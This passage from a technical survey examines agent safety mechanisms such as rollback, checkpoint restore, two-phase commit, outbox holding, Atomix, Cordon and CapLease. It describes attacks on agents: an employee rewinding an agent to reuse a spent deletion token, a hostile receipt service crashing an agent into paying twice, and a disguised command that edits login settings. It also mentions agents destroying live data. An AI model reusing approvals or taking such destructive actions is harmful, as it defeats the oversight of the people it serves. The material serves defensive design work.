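*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to groups of agents. GoEX pairs an action with an undo, and SagaLLM also records which operations depend on others. If an airline cancels a flight, the system uses this record to find the hotel and train bookings that no longer make sense and compensates for them. The record is kept outside the model because a model can lose track of earlier steps in a long conversation. Chang and Geng promise that a sequence of operations will complete in full or, if a step fails, end in a "coherently compensated return to the original state". For the shop's refund, that holds only if the "original state" includes the customer's balance but not her bank statement or inbox.

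### STRATUS and the requirement to have an undo

Neither GoEX nor a saga determines whether an agent's finished work has made matters worse. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, added such a test for agents that repair faults in cloud services. They score the severity of a system's state *s* as

μ(*s*) = *w*₁·(alerts) + *w*₂·(broken service agreements) + *w*₃·(unhealthy machines),

where the weights are positive and a complete crash counts as infinite. A repair then proceeds as follows:

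1. The repair agent records the current state. No other agent can make changes until the attempt ends.
2. The agent runs up to 20 commands. For each change, the system saves the earlier state of the affected resource on a stack.
3. The system measures the severity again. If it is no higher than before, the changes stay.
4. If the severity has risen or the system has crashed, an undo agent works down the stack and restores the saved states, newest first.

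Every attempt therefore ends with a severity no higher than it started with, so a series of attempts never ends above the severity of the original fault. In one of the paper's illustrations, an agent installs a faulty software version and the severity rises from 15 to 24 and then 30, so STRATUS restores the state with severity 15. In another, an upgrade raises the severity from 15 to 22 before lowering it to 11, and STRATUS keeps the result.

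The guarantee applies only between attempts, so customers still experience the severity of 22 while the upgrade is running. It also covers only what the score measures. Deleting an old archive might trigger no alert, break no agreement and leave every machine healthy, in which case the deletion would pass the severity test and not be rolled back.

STRATUS has a separate rule for that case that forbids any action without an undo. The system rejects destructive commands or converts them into recoverable ones, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. This rule is more valuable than the severity test for preventing irreversible actions, but it depends on recognising which commands are destructive, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may miss some. Their proof also assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly, which they describe as a practical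 challenge for application data and interactions with outside systems.

They tested STRATUS on two sets of simulated cloud failures, using GPT-4o for the agents in this table:

| Benchmark | STRATUS | Best other agent |
|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab, 13 problems | 69.2% solved | 46.2% solved |
| ITBench, 18 problems | 50.0% solved | 9.2% solved |

Undoing failed attempts contributed much of STRATUS's success on AIOpsLab. STRATUS solved two of the 13 problems with a single attempt, three when it could retry from the state the failed attempt had left, and nine when it undid each failed attempt before retrying. The extra attempts raised its average time per problem to about 14 minutes, compared with under four for the benchmark's own agent.

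The ITBench figure overstates how well STRATUS works. In eight of those problems, STRATUS succeeded by restarting the failing components one by one, which worked because a restart cleared the benchmark's simulated faults. Chen and colleagues note that a restart would not fix a wrong setting or a broken disk. Experience outside test environments is also scarce. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review that describes STRATUS's safety condition as a rollback mechanism, found that the evidence for practices like this comes mainly from code repositories and testbeds.

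### What a restored agent does twice

Many agent frameworks, the software kits with which developers build harnesses, can save a checkpoint of the agent's conversation and return to it after an error. The services that the agent has called keep whatever they did in the meantime. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, give an example:

1. A user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent invents a reference number, and the bank makes the transfer.
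2. The agent contacts a receipt service that Bob controls. The service returns a malformed answer that crashes the agent.
3. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the transfer, so the agent has no memory of having paid.
4. The agent sends the request again with a new reference number. The bank treats it as a new payment, and Bob has $1,000.

Idempotency keys are supposed to stop a repeated request from taking effect twice. This works when a conventional program resends an identical request. But a language model writes the request again, and small rounding differences in the hardware can change the text even when random sampling is turned off.

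In tests with a simulated bank, the agent paid twice in all ten runs that were restored from a checkpoint, and in none of the ten runs that weren't. The checkpoint always came just before the payment, so the tests don't measure how often a restore would be so badly timed. Zheng, Yang and colleagues also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that guaranteed a tool call would take effect exactly once. Users of these frameworks had reported repeated emails and card charges.

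Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also let it reuse an approval. In their second attack, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent receives a single-use token and deletes the data. A dishonest employee then rewinds the agent to the moment before the deletion and tells it to delete another customer's data with the same token. The attack worked in both attempts when the server checked only the token's signature, but failed every time when the server kept a list of used tokens. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) warn in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that retries, handovers and restarts after a crash can also make one approval count several times. They recommend storing the number of uses with the issuer, where a rewind cannot reset it.

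The proposed remedy, also called ACRFence, would sit between the agent and its tools and keep a log of every irreversible call. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new call with the log:

- If only details such as the reference number differ, ACRFence returns the recorded answer without making the call again.
- If the amount or recipient differs, it blocks the call, shows the agent the earlier one, and requires the agent to declare that it is starting a new branch.
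- If the call reuses a spent approval, it tells the agent before the attempt.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues had not built ACRFence when they described it, and they acknowledge that the model that compares calls could misjudge one or be misled by an attacker's text. The shop could make refunds much safer with ordinary code. If the harness builds the key from the job and the account, as in `job-88/C-20417/refund`, the restored agent's request carries the same key as the original. This works only if the harness stores the job number outside the checkpoint and the payment provider still has the key on record.

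Even the agent's own state can be hard to restore completely. The server that runs a model often keeps intermediate results from text it has already processed, to avoid recomputing them. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests on seven model families in which results left over from an abandoned attempt changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 audited cases, even though the request no longer contained the abandoned text. Rebuilding the stored results fixed every case.

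### When restoring is safe

A runtime can refuse an unsafe restore only if it has kept the right information. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026) identify this information in *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* In their example, an agent buying one laptop for a school saves a checkpoint, obtains the school's approval and authorises payment to supplier R. It then restores the checkpoint to look at supplier L. The restored workspace has no record of the approval or the payment, so a runtime that relied on it might request approval again or pay both suppliers.

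Under their definition, a restore is safe if two conditions hold. Everything the agent can do next must comply with the policy, counting all the actions that the runtime authorised before the restore. Every result that the task still requires must also remain achievable, unless whoever required it has agreed to drop it. To check this, the runtime needs a record that the agent cannot alter, containing:

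- the structure of the task and the results it still requires;
- which calls refer to the same real action;
- which actions the runtime has authorised and how far each call has got;
- which rules apply to a call that overlaps the restore.

Zheng, Song and colleagues prove that a checker missing any one of these will sometimes give the wrong answer. For each item, they construct two situations that look identical without it but require opposite decisions. For instance, a restored call to "approve purchase 42" has the same text whether it repeats the earlier approval or needs a new one.

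The checker lists every way the task could finish within the policy. It then removes any that could leave a required result impossible to reach, and repeats this until nothing changes. The remaining ones are the largest set of continuations that the runtime can safely allow. If none remain, the checker returns a proof that no set of rules would make the restore safe. Checking accepted cases with 2 to 128 possible results took 0.11 to 53.47 milliseconds. The proof checker Lean has verified the core of the method, and the paper proves the more general version by hand.

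The method requires the shop to register in advance which calls a task may contain, and every call must pass through the runtime. This is practical for closing accounts but much harder for an agent that writes its own scripts. A safe restore also doesn't undo the payment to supplier R. The checker prevents a second payment, but recovering the first would require a compensating action.

### How well current agents recover

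Files are easier to restore than the outside world, and rolling them back has a large measured benefit. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a tool that returns both its conversation and its working folder to an earlier checkpoint. Before rewinding, the agent writes a note about what went wrong, and it keeps that note afterward.

They tested the tool on 82 long engineering tasks that they had adapted from existing benchmarks. After each failed submission, the agent learned the first requirement it had not met. With GPT-5.4, the results were:

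| What the agent could do after a mistake | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Carry on from the current state | 62.2% |
| Rewind files and conversation, keeping notes | 87.8% |
| Rewind the files but not the conversation | 65.9% |
| Rewind both, without notes | 51.2% |
| Rewind the conversation but not the files | 43.9% |

In tests, an agent that rewound its conversation but not its files did worse than one that never rewound. When it resumed, its conversation history no longer matched its files. An agent whose framework restores only the conversation faces the same mismatch, although these tests did not measure the effect when outside services are involved.

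The tasks are a favourable test for rewinding because many involve steps that the tools cannot undo by themselves, such as overwriting a source file. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which other researchers designed, rewinding raised the success rate only from 78.7% to 83.1%. It also did not rescue most runs that were already stuck. Starting from 50 such runs, agents completed 30% with the rewind tool and 8% without it.

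AgentRewind restores nothing outside the working folder. It avoids one cause of duplicates by reading the results of earlier calls from a log instead of repeating the calls, but this covers only calls made before the checkpoint. If the agent paid Bob after the checkpoint and then rewound, the payment would stand, and the agent could learn only from its own note that it shouldn't pay him again.

### Undo as a destructive power

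A restore discards the good work done since the checkpoint along with the bad. Zhuang and colleagues describe a task in which an agent had to repair an astronomy library and leave six deliberately damaged test files unchanged. Agents that restarted from the beginning after each failure recovered the test files every time but lost the finished repairs. One run restarted 26 times and never completed the task. An agent with a rewind tool went back only to the step that had overwritten the files, and it completed the task.

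Restoring too much also lowers the average completion rate. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, agents that started over after each failure completed 70.8% of the tasks, while agents that carried on completed 78.7%. This result, together with the duplicate payments and reused approvals, is direct evidence that a restore facility can do harm. It can also put other people's work at risk. Users of the code editor Cursor have reported that undoing one agent's changes also reverted those of unrelated agents.

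A designer can limit an agent's power to roll back. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, let the agent request a rollback but not perform one. A reviewing model decides whether the request is justified. If it is, a selector looks for the latest checkpoint that doesn't contain the cause of the failure, to preserve as much finished work as possible. Their system raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points over the methods they compared it with. The reviewer and selector are language models too, so they can misjudge a request or choose the wrong checkpoint. The shop can guard against that by taking a snapshot immediately before every restore, so that an employee can reverse it.

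An agent with an undo tool may also take more risks, or its operators may grant it broader permissions, but none of these experiments measures either effect. Chen and colleagues report that STRATUS retried at least once on more than 80% of the AIOpsLab problems and at least five times on more than 30%, but they do not report whether its commands were more dangerous than they would have been without an undo. Testing this would require giving the same model the same tasks and tools, telling it in only half the runs that it can undo its actions, and counting the destructive calls in each half. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks and found that researchers focus more on storing and retrieving that information than on governing or recovering it.

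## What does holding an action back until commit achieve?

Rollback cannot recall an email that a customer has read or recover a payment without the recipient's help. The shop can avoid both problems by having the harness hold each email or payment until a person or an automated rule triggers the commit. Until then, the shop can cancel an email without harm because nobody has received it.

The idea of preparing a change and completing it later comes from databases, where several machines often have to make a change together or not at all.

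### Two-phase commit, message by message

*Notes on data base operating systems* (Gray, 1978) describes a protocol called two-phase commit. A coordinator waits until every participant has guaranteed that it can complete the change, then tells them all to complete it or abort. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) compares the procedure to a wedding, where the minister asks both partners before pronouncing them married.

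Suppose the shop keeps accounts, balances and newsletter subscriptions in three separate databases. Retiring customer C-20417 means marking the account closed, moving its $40 balance to a list of refunds due, and ending the subscription. A program at the shop acts as the coordinator:

1. The coordinator sends each database its part of the change and asks it to prepare.
2. Each database checks that it can make the change, locks the customer's row so that nobody else can alter it, and saves the old and new values to disk. It then votes yes. After that vote, it may no longer back out on its own.
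3. The coordinator receives three yes votes and writes "commit" to its own disk. From this point the change will go through, even if a machine fails and has to restart.
4. The coordinator sends "commit" to all three databases. Each one makes its change permanent, releases its lock and confirms.

If a database votes no or doesn't answer in time, the coordinator writes "abort" instead, and the databases discard the change.

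Suppose the coordinator fails just after the databases have voted. They cannot safely abort, because the coordinator may have written "commit" before it failed and would act on that when it restarted. They cannot safely commit either, because one vote may have arrived too late and the coordinator may have written "abort". They have to wait, and nobody can change the customer's row in any of the databases until the coordinator returns.

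The databases can query each other for the outcome, but this helps only if one of them has recorded it. *Nonblocking Commit Protocols* (Skeen, 1981) describes a case in which the coordinator and one participant fail together. If the shop's coordinator and the accounts database fail together, the two surviving databases cannot find out whether the accounts database had voted no or had already received "commit" and closed the account.

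Skeen showed that an extra step removes the problem. The coordinator first tells everyone that all the votes were yes, and nobody commits until everyone has received that message. The machines still running after a crash can then work out a safe outcome among themselves. The extra step requires another round of messages, and the proof assumes that the network never fails and always reports correctly which machines have crashed.

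Two-phase commit guarantees that either all three databases make the change or none does, but it does not check whether the change is wise. Even if the customer has asked the shop to keep her account open, the databases will vote yes, because each of them can make the change.

Designers of agent systems therefore keep the split between preparing and committing but add a decision between the two, made by a person, a fixed rule or another model. A person may take from Friday to Monday to decide, and the shop cannot lock a customer's records for that long. The agent systems described below store a record of the intended action and leave the data unlocked while they wait, so they need a way to check whether the data has changed in the meantime.

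### Why an email server cannot take part

A participant in two-phase commit needs an operation that prepares an action and guarantees that the participant will complete it if asked. An ordinary email server has no such operation and simply delivers the messages it accepts. A typical web service pays a refund as soon as it receives the request. Mohammadi and colleagues name email servers, ordinary web services and basic file operations as tools that lack this support. The operators of these services also have little reason to add it, since a payment company would not want its own records frozen because a shop's coordinator had crashed.

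Some services offer a looser arrangement called try-confirm-cancel. The "try" call sets something aside, the "confirm" call completes the action, and the "cancel" call releases what was set aside. Card payments often work this way. A hotel asks the bank to set aside $100, and later either collects the money or lets the hold lapse. Because holds lapse, a client program that crashes cannot tie up the bank's records forever. But a confirmation that arrives too late will fail, even if other services have already confirmed their parts of the same job.

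When a service has no such calls, the shop can hold the request on its own side. In the outbox pattern, a program writes each outgoing message to a table in the same database, and in the same transaction, as the change that the message is about:

```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE customers SET status = 'closed' WHERE id = 'C-20417';
INSERT INTO outbox (id, recipient, template, status)
VALUES ('job-88/C-20417/email', 'C-20417', 'account-closed', 'held');
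COMMIT;
```

The database saves both rows or neither, so it never contains a closed account without a matching email, or the reverse. A separate program reads the outbox and normally sends each message as soon as it can. To hold messages for a decision, the shop's programmers make the program skip every row whose status is not "approved". If the program crashes after sending a message but before recording that it did, it may send the message again when it restarts, unless the receiving service recognises the repeated identifier.

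miclchen suggests holding actions in Gmail drafts, tentative Google Calendar events and scheduled Slack messages, and in the harness's own queue for services with no equivalent feature. If the reviewer does nothing, a draft stays unsent, but a scheduled message goes out at its set time. A draft is held only if the agent's credential does not also allow it to send email.

Engineers often approve a plan before changing a system's configuration. Terraform, a tool that sets up servers and databases from text files, can save a plan listing everything it would create, change or destroy. An engineer reads the plan and then uses Terraform to apply it. Terraform rejects the plan if its own record of the system has changed since it made the plan.

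Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, combines several of these substitutes. The system puts a price on each risky call, based on how much the call could lose, and runs the call only if the price fits within what remains of a fixed budget. Otherwise it replaces the call with something milder:

| What the agent asked for | What the system does instead |
|---|---|
| Overwrite existing data | Work out the difference and record it without applying it |
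| Delete data irreversibly | Log the proposed deletion |
| Make a payment above a set limit | Draft the payment for a person to approve |
| Commit the company to something with an outsider | Pass the request to a person |

Payments below the limit run immediately, without being held. If the shop set the limit at $50, it would hold back none of its 1,200 refunds of $40, which total $48,000.

### How Atomix releases a held effect

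Atomix, the system that sorts effects by whether they can be undone and delayed, handles everything from the first call to the final release. Suppose one of the shop's agents is retiring account C-20417 while a second agent is reading customers' emails and marking the accounts their owners want to keep.

1. The retiring agent makes its calls. Atomix closes the account immediately, because the shop can reopen it. It holds the refund and the email, and tells the agent that they are queued.
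2. Every call gets a number from a single rising sequence. A transaction's number, *e*(*T*), is the highest number among its calls. Suppose the retiring agent's transaction has number 10 and the second agent's has number 7.
3. When all the calls have returned, the harness seals the transaction, which fixes the list of what it read and what it will change. If a tool later tries to add anything, Atomix aborts the transaction.
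4. For each resource *r*, Atomix keeps a number called the frontier. It may rise to 10 only when every transaction numbered below 10 that touches *r* has finished. A sealed transaction may commit only when frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource it read or changed. Transaction 10 must therefore wait for transaction 7, but not for work on other customers.
5. Atomix compares the current version of each record with the version the agent read. If the second agent has since marked the account "keep open", the versions differ. Atomix aborts transaction 10, reopens the account, discards the refund and the email, and schedules another attempt.
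6. If the shop has supplied a check of its own, Atomix runs it now. This is where a rule or a person can refuse.
7. Atomix releases the refund and the email, and treats the closure as final.

The second agent's mark stops the email in step 5 only because both agents work through Atomix. If an employee had marked the account from the administrator's console, the version number would not have changed. The waiting rule also depends on the harness raising the frontier correctly. In tests by Mohammadi and colleagues, all 200 transactions committed out of order when they raised the frontier too early, and all 200 waited indefinitely when it never rose.

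### Five hundred messages that should have stayed put

To test the holding mechanism, Mohammadi and colleagues gave several systems a job that ended with sending an irreversible message, then made the job fail before it finished. They ran 100 trials for each of five causes of failure: a tool failed, the harness chose a competing plan, the data changed, a final check did not pass, or time ran out. A real server recorded every message it received.

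| System | Messages sent wrongly, out of 500 | Causes that let them out |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 | None |
| Try-confirm-cancel, written for the email tool | 0 | None |
| Locks with a log and rollback, written for the email tool | 0 | None |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 | Tool failure and time-out |
| Atomix with the message in the wrong effect class | 300 | Competing plan, changed data and time-out |
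| Compensation alone | 400 | All except the final check |
| No transactions | 500 | All |

Compensation acts only after a message is sent, and checkpoint replay sent messages when it repeated calls after an error. All seven systems delivered all 500 messages that were supposed to go out, so the zeros don't come from blocking every message.

Atomix is designed to hold messages until a job is complete, so sending none from failed jobs mainly confirms that the program works as intended. The 300 wrongly classified messages are more useful to a designer. Atomix sent them without holding them because one label was wrong in the adapter, the code that describes a tool to Atomix. Adapters that listed too few resources also caused problems, allowing conflicting changes in 66 of 200 trials. Adapters that listed too many allowed none, though they can make jobs wait unnecessarily.

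The two older mechanisms, try-confirm-cancel and locks with a log, were as safe as Atomix in this test, but only because a programmer had fitted them to the email tool. In a separate test where try-confirm-cancel covered only the database, every abandoned plan still sent a message. Fitting try-confirm-cancel to a tool took about 50 lines of code, locks with a log took about 30, and an Atomix adapter took about 17. The advantage of Atomix in this test was less work per tool, which means programmers short of time would leave fewer tools uncovered.

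Holding messages back also doesn't make agents worse at recovering from errors. On simulated retail tasks in which 30% of tool calls failed, agents finished 57% of tasks cleanly with Atomix, 53% with checkpoint replay, and at most 7% with the other methods. The difference between Atomix and checkpoint replay could be due to chance.

These figures don't cover bad decisions, which Mohammadi and colleagues tested by also submitting 22 transactions that were complete and in order but broke the rules of the task. Atomix committed all 22, but it committed none after they added a check written to catch such cases. Like the databases in two-phase commit, Atomix establishes that a job is ready to commit, and someone else has to judge whether it should be committed.

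### When the second release fails

Suppose the reviewer approves everything and Atomix pays the refund, but the email server then rejects the message. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records which effect went out and which didn't, leaving the job half done. Two-phase commit would have prevented this by getting a guarantee from the email server that it would accept the message before Atomix paid the refund. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that no software placed in front of the two services can make up for the lack of that guarantee.

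The shop can still choose which effect to release first, and so which one is left undone if the second fails. If the refund goes first and the email fails, an employee can write to the customer later, but if the email goes first and the refund fails, the customer has been told about money that is not on its way. It is safer to start with the effect that is most likely to fail and end with the one that a person can easily finish by hand. Atomix releases held effects in the order the agent called them, so the order depends on the model unless the shop sets it, for instance by starting the email as a separate job once the payment provider has confirmed the refund.

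### Reviewing a batch

In miclchen's proposal, software between the agent and its services sorts every action into one of three tiers. Green actions, such as reading a file, run immediately. Yellow actions, such as creating a calendar event, wait in a queue while the agent carries on. Red actions, such as deleting data that has no version history, wait until a person explicitly approves each one.

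The post describes an hour of a recruiting agent's work. The agent reads 15 emails, drafts 8 replies, creates 3 interview events, updates the status of 5 candidates and writes a summary for the hiring manager. The reviewer receives a notification of 17 pending actions and can approve them all, reject some or edit them. The agent also tries to delete the file of a candidate who has withdrawn, and the reviewer sees that request separately. miclchen guesses that skimming the whole batch would take three to five minutes, but nobody has tested the proposal.

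The post's tiers are harder to apply than they seem, because it puts messages to people outside the organisation in the red tier but replies to candidates in the yellow one. The shop would face the same choice over its 1,200 emails to customers. One click could send them all in the yellow tier, while in the red tier a reviewer would have to approve 1,200 nearly identical messages one at a time and would probably soon stop reading them.

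The shop could arrange the batch so that differences are easy to find. The reviewer could read the email template once, check the refund total, and look individually at accounts that stand out, such as those with a large balance or a recent message from the owner.

### What the approver can see

Even a careful reviewer can approve a harmful action if the screen doesn't show what it will do. *Cordon*, by Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), describes an agent that is investigating a checkout fault and asks to run what looks like a routine helper command. The command adds a line to a file that controls remote logins to the computer, but a reviewer who sees only the command's name has no reason to refuse.

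Their system, Cordon, runs the command first on a temporary copy of the files and then examines what it did:

1. While preparing, Cordon applies changes to the copy. Later steps read from the copy, so the agent can build on its own work. Messages and other outside actions go into an outbox. Each entry records the destination, the content, which earlier results the content came from, what approval it has, an identifier that prevents duplicates, and whether it has gone out.
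2. While validating, Cordon checks the file changes and the pending messages together against the user's current request, the agent's permissions and the organisation's policy.
3. If the checks succeed, Cordon applies the changes to the real files and releases the approved messages. Otherwise it discards the copy and cancels the messages.

In the checkout case, validation finds a change to a sensitive file and blocks it. In another case, a clean-up command stays inside its permitted folder but deletes far more files than the policy allows. Cordon counts the deletions in the copy and aborts.

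Cordon also tracks where content came from, which helps prevent leaks of secrets. An agent might read a log that contains a secret key, summarise it and prepare a message to colleagues. Each step is reasonable, and the message may not contain the key in its original form. Cordon's record connects the message to the log, so the policy can stop the message from going to anyone who shouldn't have the secret.

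Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks that each led an agent into a harmful action. Cordon stopped all 45 actions before they took effect, whereas all 45 took effect without protection. Imitations of nine existing kinds of defence, each tested on five of the tasks, stopped 14 actions in total, missed 26 and detected 5 only after they took effect. The comparison favours Cordon because its designers built the tasks around five kinds of harm that it checks for. On subsets of two ordinary benchmarks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it, scoring 90.0% with it and 87.5% without it on one, and 100% in both cases on the other.

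The effect of stopping an action also depends on who decides what happens next. When Cordon stops an action for approval, a reviewer who approves everything only delays the harm. In timing runs with an approve-everything policy, the average task took 31 seconds instead of 26.

A trial run is safe only if it cannot reach the live data. In the July incident, the agent gave Prisma a live database as a scratch copy, and Prisma emptied it. Cordon guards against this by letting a command write only to the temporary copy and by blocking network access unless the tool has declared that it needs it. Cordon cannot protect against tools whose effects it cannot observe, so it either blocks them or records that they were outside its control.

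### Whether the approved action is the one that runs

An agent might show a reviewer one email and then edit the draft before it goes out. To prevent this, the approval has to apply to an exact action. Cordon ties each approval to one object, one action, one destination and a limited period. Before committing, it also writes a list of the planned changes, and it applies the file changes only if they still match that list. A simpler option for the shop is to store a fingerprint of each approved email, computed from the recipient and the text, and have the sending program recompute it to check that neither has changed.

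An action with single-use approval can also run twice, even if nobody has restored the agent from a checkpoint. If the bank makes an approved transfer but its reply gets lost, the agent requests the transfer again. A system that records only which tokens it has received then issues a new token, and the bank pays a second time. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested three model families in 10,152 trials where a call's outcome was uncertain, and found that the agents often repeated an equivalent call.

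They built a system called CapLease, which keeps a lasting record of the approval itself:

1. Issue: CapLease stores the exact action, the user's confirmation and the number of permitted uses. If the agent asks again on the strength of the same confirmation, it gets the same record back, with no extra uses.
2. Prepare: Before the call, CapLease marks one use as taken and gives it a fixed key. If several copies of the agent try at once, only one of them can take it.
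3. Commit: The bank returns a receipt with the same key, and CapLease marks the use as finished.

If the reply gets lost between the second and third steps, the agent retries with the same key, and the bank returns the earlier result. If the bank doesn't recognise repeated keys, CapLease can still limit how many uses it grants, but it cannot guarantee that the money moves only once.

Xu and colleagues also built a version that kept the same records on a server and gave the agent only a reference to them. It gave the same protection, so the shop can choose whichever suits its systems, provided the record survives crashes and restarts. Deciding whether two calls are the same action is harder. Software must treat "$500" and "500.00 USD" as equal but notice a different recipient. CapLease rejects calls it cannot classify as the same or different.

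### Whether the facts still hold

Suppose a reviewer approves the shop's batch of emails on Friday evening and they go out on Monday morning. On Saturday, a customer logs in and places an order. Her email is still the one the reviewer approved, but her account is no longer dormant.

An expiry time reduces this risk without removing it, since the customer could log in a minute after the approval. For the database, the shop can put the condition into the command itself:

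```sql
UPDATE customers SET status = 'closed'
WHERE id = 'C-20417' AND last_login < '2025-01-01';
```

The database tests the condition at the moment of the change, and if the customer has logged in since that date, it changes nothing. An email server can't test a condition in the shop's database, so the sending program has to read the account just before it sends the message. This shortens the gap between the check and the action from a weekend to perhaps a few milliseconds. If the condition fails, the program should return the item to the reviewer instead of dropping it silently, because the refund for the same customer may also need to be cancelled.

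### What to tell the agent about a queued email

If an agent treats a held email as sent, it may write a second one that refers to the first, which the customer has not received. miclchen describes two ways to handle this. The harness can show the agent that the email is pending, or it can let the agent work in a simulated world where the email has gone out and reconcile any differences later. The first approach requires the agent to track pending actions. With the second, a single rejection can invalidate everything the agent did afterwards.

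The simulated world works well for files, which is how Cordon uses it. An edited copy behaves just as the edited original would. It works badly for email, because the customer in the simulation never answers. The shop could therefore show the agent its own file changes as if they were real, but return a plain notice for each held message:

```json
{
  "status": "held",
  "effect_id": "job-88/C-20417/email",
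  "note": "Not sent. Waiting for approval. Do not repeat this call."
}
```

The note makes a repeated call less likely, but it is only an instruction. The identifier protects more reliably if the outbox rejects a second row with the same identifier.

In some tasks, one step needs the result of an action that is still being held. Suppose the email to a customer must quote the payment provider's reference number for her refund. The provider creates that number only when it issues the refund, but the refund is held until the whole job, including the email, is finished. The agent might invent a number. To prevent this, the shop can leave a blank in the email template for the sending program to fill in after the refund goes through, or make the refund and the email two separate jobs.

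When the refund and the email are separate jobs, the reviewer's screen must account for the dependency between them. If the reviewer rejects the refund but approves the email, the customer will read about a payment that the shop has decided not to make. The harness should therefore record that the email depends on the refund, and cancel the email if the reviewer rejects the refund.

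## How do the four mechanisms handle the same task?

A reviewer can reject a refund for the right reason only if they know the customer doesn't belong in the batch. Suppose the shop's agent treats everyone who has not logged in since 1 January 2025 as dormant and selects 1,200 accounts, each with a balance of $40. Fourteen of them belong to active customers with a standing order for a monthly delivery, which the shop renews automatically, so they never need to log in.

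Google once lost far more data to the same kind of inference. *The Evolution of Automation at Google* describes a storage cluster whose engineers had left the first disk in each machine unused to improve speed. A year later, an automated process that treated any machine with an unused first disk as empty wiped the whole cluster. Google still had live copies of the data elsewhere.

### One mechanism at a time

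With capabilities alone, the harness gives the agent a handle for closing the 1,200 accounts the agent selected, and tokens for one refund and one email to each owner. The agent cannot delete anything, but the 14 accounts are on the list, so it closes them, the shop pays out $560, and 14 customers get an email saying their accounts are closed. The records survive, and an employee can reopen the accounts after somebody complains. If a programmer had compiled the list from order records, the handle would have rejected the 14, but only because the programmer's query had left them out.

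Typed definitions alone lead to the same closures, refunds and emails. `retire_account` accepts all 14 numbers because they are well formed. Unlike the handle, the schema would also have accepted accounts outside the 1,200.

With rollback alone, the agent has an ordinary database login and could have deleted the records. Suppose it closes the accounts as asked, and the shop has saved their earlier status. On the third day, a customer asks why her delivery hasn't arrived. An employee finds the other 13 accounts and restores all 14. The refunds and emails went out on the first day, so the shop can only compensate for them.

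With holding alone, nothing happens to the 14 customers at first, because their closures, refunds and emails wait among 3,600 entries. If the reviewer rejects the 42 entries that concern them, the shop has nothing to repair. If the reviewer approves the whole batch, the result is the same as with capabilities. The 14 accounts have ordinary balances, so they don't stand out. A reviewer who opens 20 accounts at random has a 21% chance of seeing at least one of them. The chance rises to 50% with 58 accounts and 95% with 230. A reviewer who opens one of the 14 will recognise the mistake only if the screen shows standing orders.

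| | Capabilities | Typed definitions | Rollback | Holding until commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent cannot express | Operations it holds no reference for | Calls outside the schema | Nothing | Nothing |
| What can still go wrong | It closes a wrong account on the list | It closes any account with a well-formed number | Money and emails leave, or the recovery period ends too soon | The reviewer approves the 14 with the rest |
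| Trusted base | The wrapper's code, the author of the list, and the absence of stray credentials | The server's validation and the code behind each tool | The saved copy, its credential and the restore procedure | The outbox, the sending program, the labels that decide what waits, and the reviewer |
| When somebody catches the error | After a complaint | After a complaint | After a complaint, with the earlier status still on record | Before release, if the reviewer checks the right facts |
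| What the designer must supply | A narrow handle for each task | A schema and a purpose-built tool | Copies the agent cannot delete, and compensations | A queue, a clear display and somebody to decide |

### Why the 14 calls look correct

Each mechanism examines only part of what happens. Chen and colleagues, who built Cordon, write π_M(H) for the part of a history H that a mechanism M can observe. If π_M(H) = π_M(H′), where H is acceptable and H′ is harmful, then M cannot reliably allow H and block H′. The calls to close a dormant account and one of the 14 contain different account numbers, but the handle has no data that connects either number to a standing order, so both calls pass its checks.

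Checking the same facts more rigorously doesn't help. Eisenach and colleagues note that their proofs establish what a tool call can do, not whether the model should have made it. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao concede that their policy checker cannot make up for a source that the policy's author was wrong to trust, and the shop's policy trusts the agent's list.

People can make this mistake too. Atlassian (2022), which makes the project-tracking software Jira, reported in its post-incident review that its engineers deleted 883 customer sites in 23 minutes. They meant to remove one outdated app from those sites, but the team requesting the deletion had given them the sites' identifiers instead of the app's. The interface accepted both kinds of identifier and deleted whatever the identifier referred to.

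Three checks missed the error. Reviewers checked which operation the script called but didn't check the identifiers. The test environment didn't contain those identifiers. A first live run on 30 sites succeeded because its list was made before the misunderstanding. A trial run at the shop could also miss the problem, since 30 accounts drawn at random from its 1,200 would include none of the 14 about 70% of the time.

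Typed definitions would have helped Atlassian, because an interface with separate types for sites and apps would have rejected the list. They cannot help the shop in the same way, since active and dormant customers have the same kind of account number. The shop could create a `DormantAccountId` type, but some code would still have to decide which accounts qualify.

### Who has time to notice

Holding and rollback both leave time to find a mistake. While the shop holds the effects, only its staff can notice the mistake, because nothing has happened to the customers yet. With rollback, the customers can notice it too, and they know best whether their accounts are dormant.

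At Atlassian, a customer filed the first support ticket eight minutes after the script started. The company's monitoring detected nothing because the deletions went through a standard workflow. Engineers took more than an hour to connect the ticket to the script, which had finished by then. The deletion also removed some customers' contact details, so they could not file tickets in the usual way. The shop would have the same problem if its complaint form required a login, because customers whose accounts were closed could not log in.

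Backups limited data loss to five minutes for any customer, but some sites stayed down for up to 14 days. Atlassian knew how to restore one site but had never built a way to restore hundreds at once. In a November 2022 update, Atlassian described a new control that would suspend a site for 14 days before deleting it. Users would lose access immediately, while the site's administrators would see an alert and could ask for the site back.

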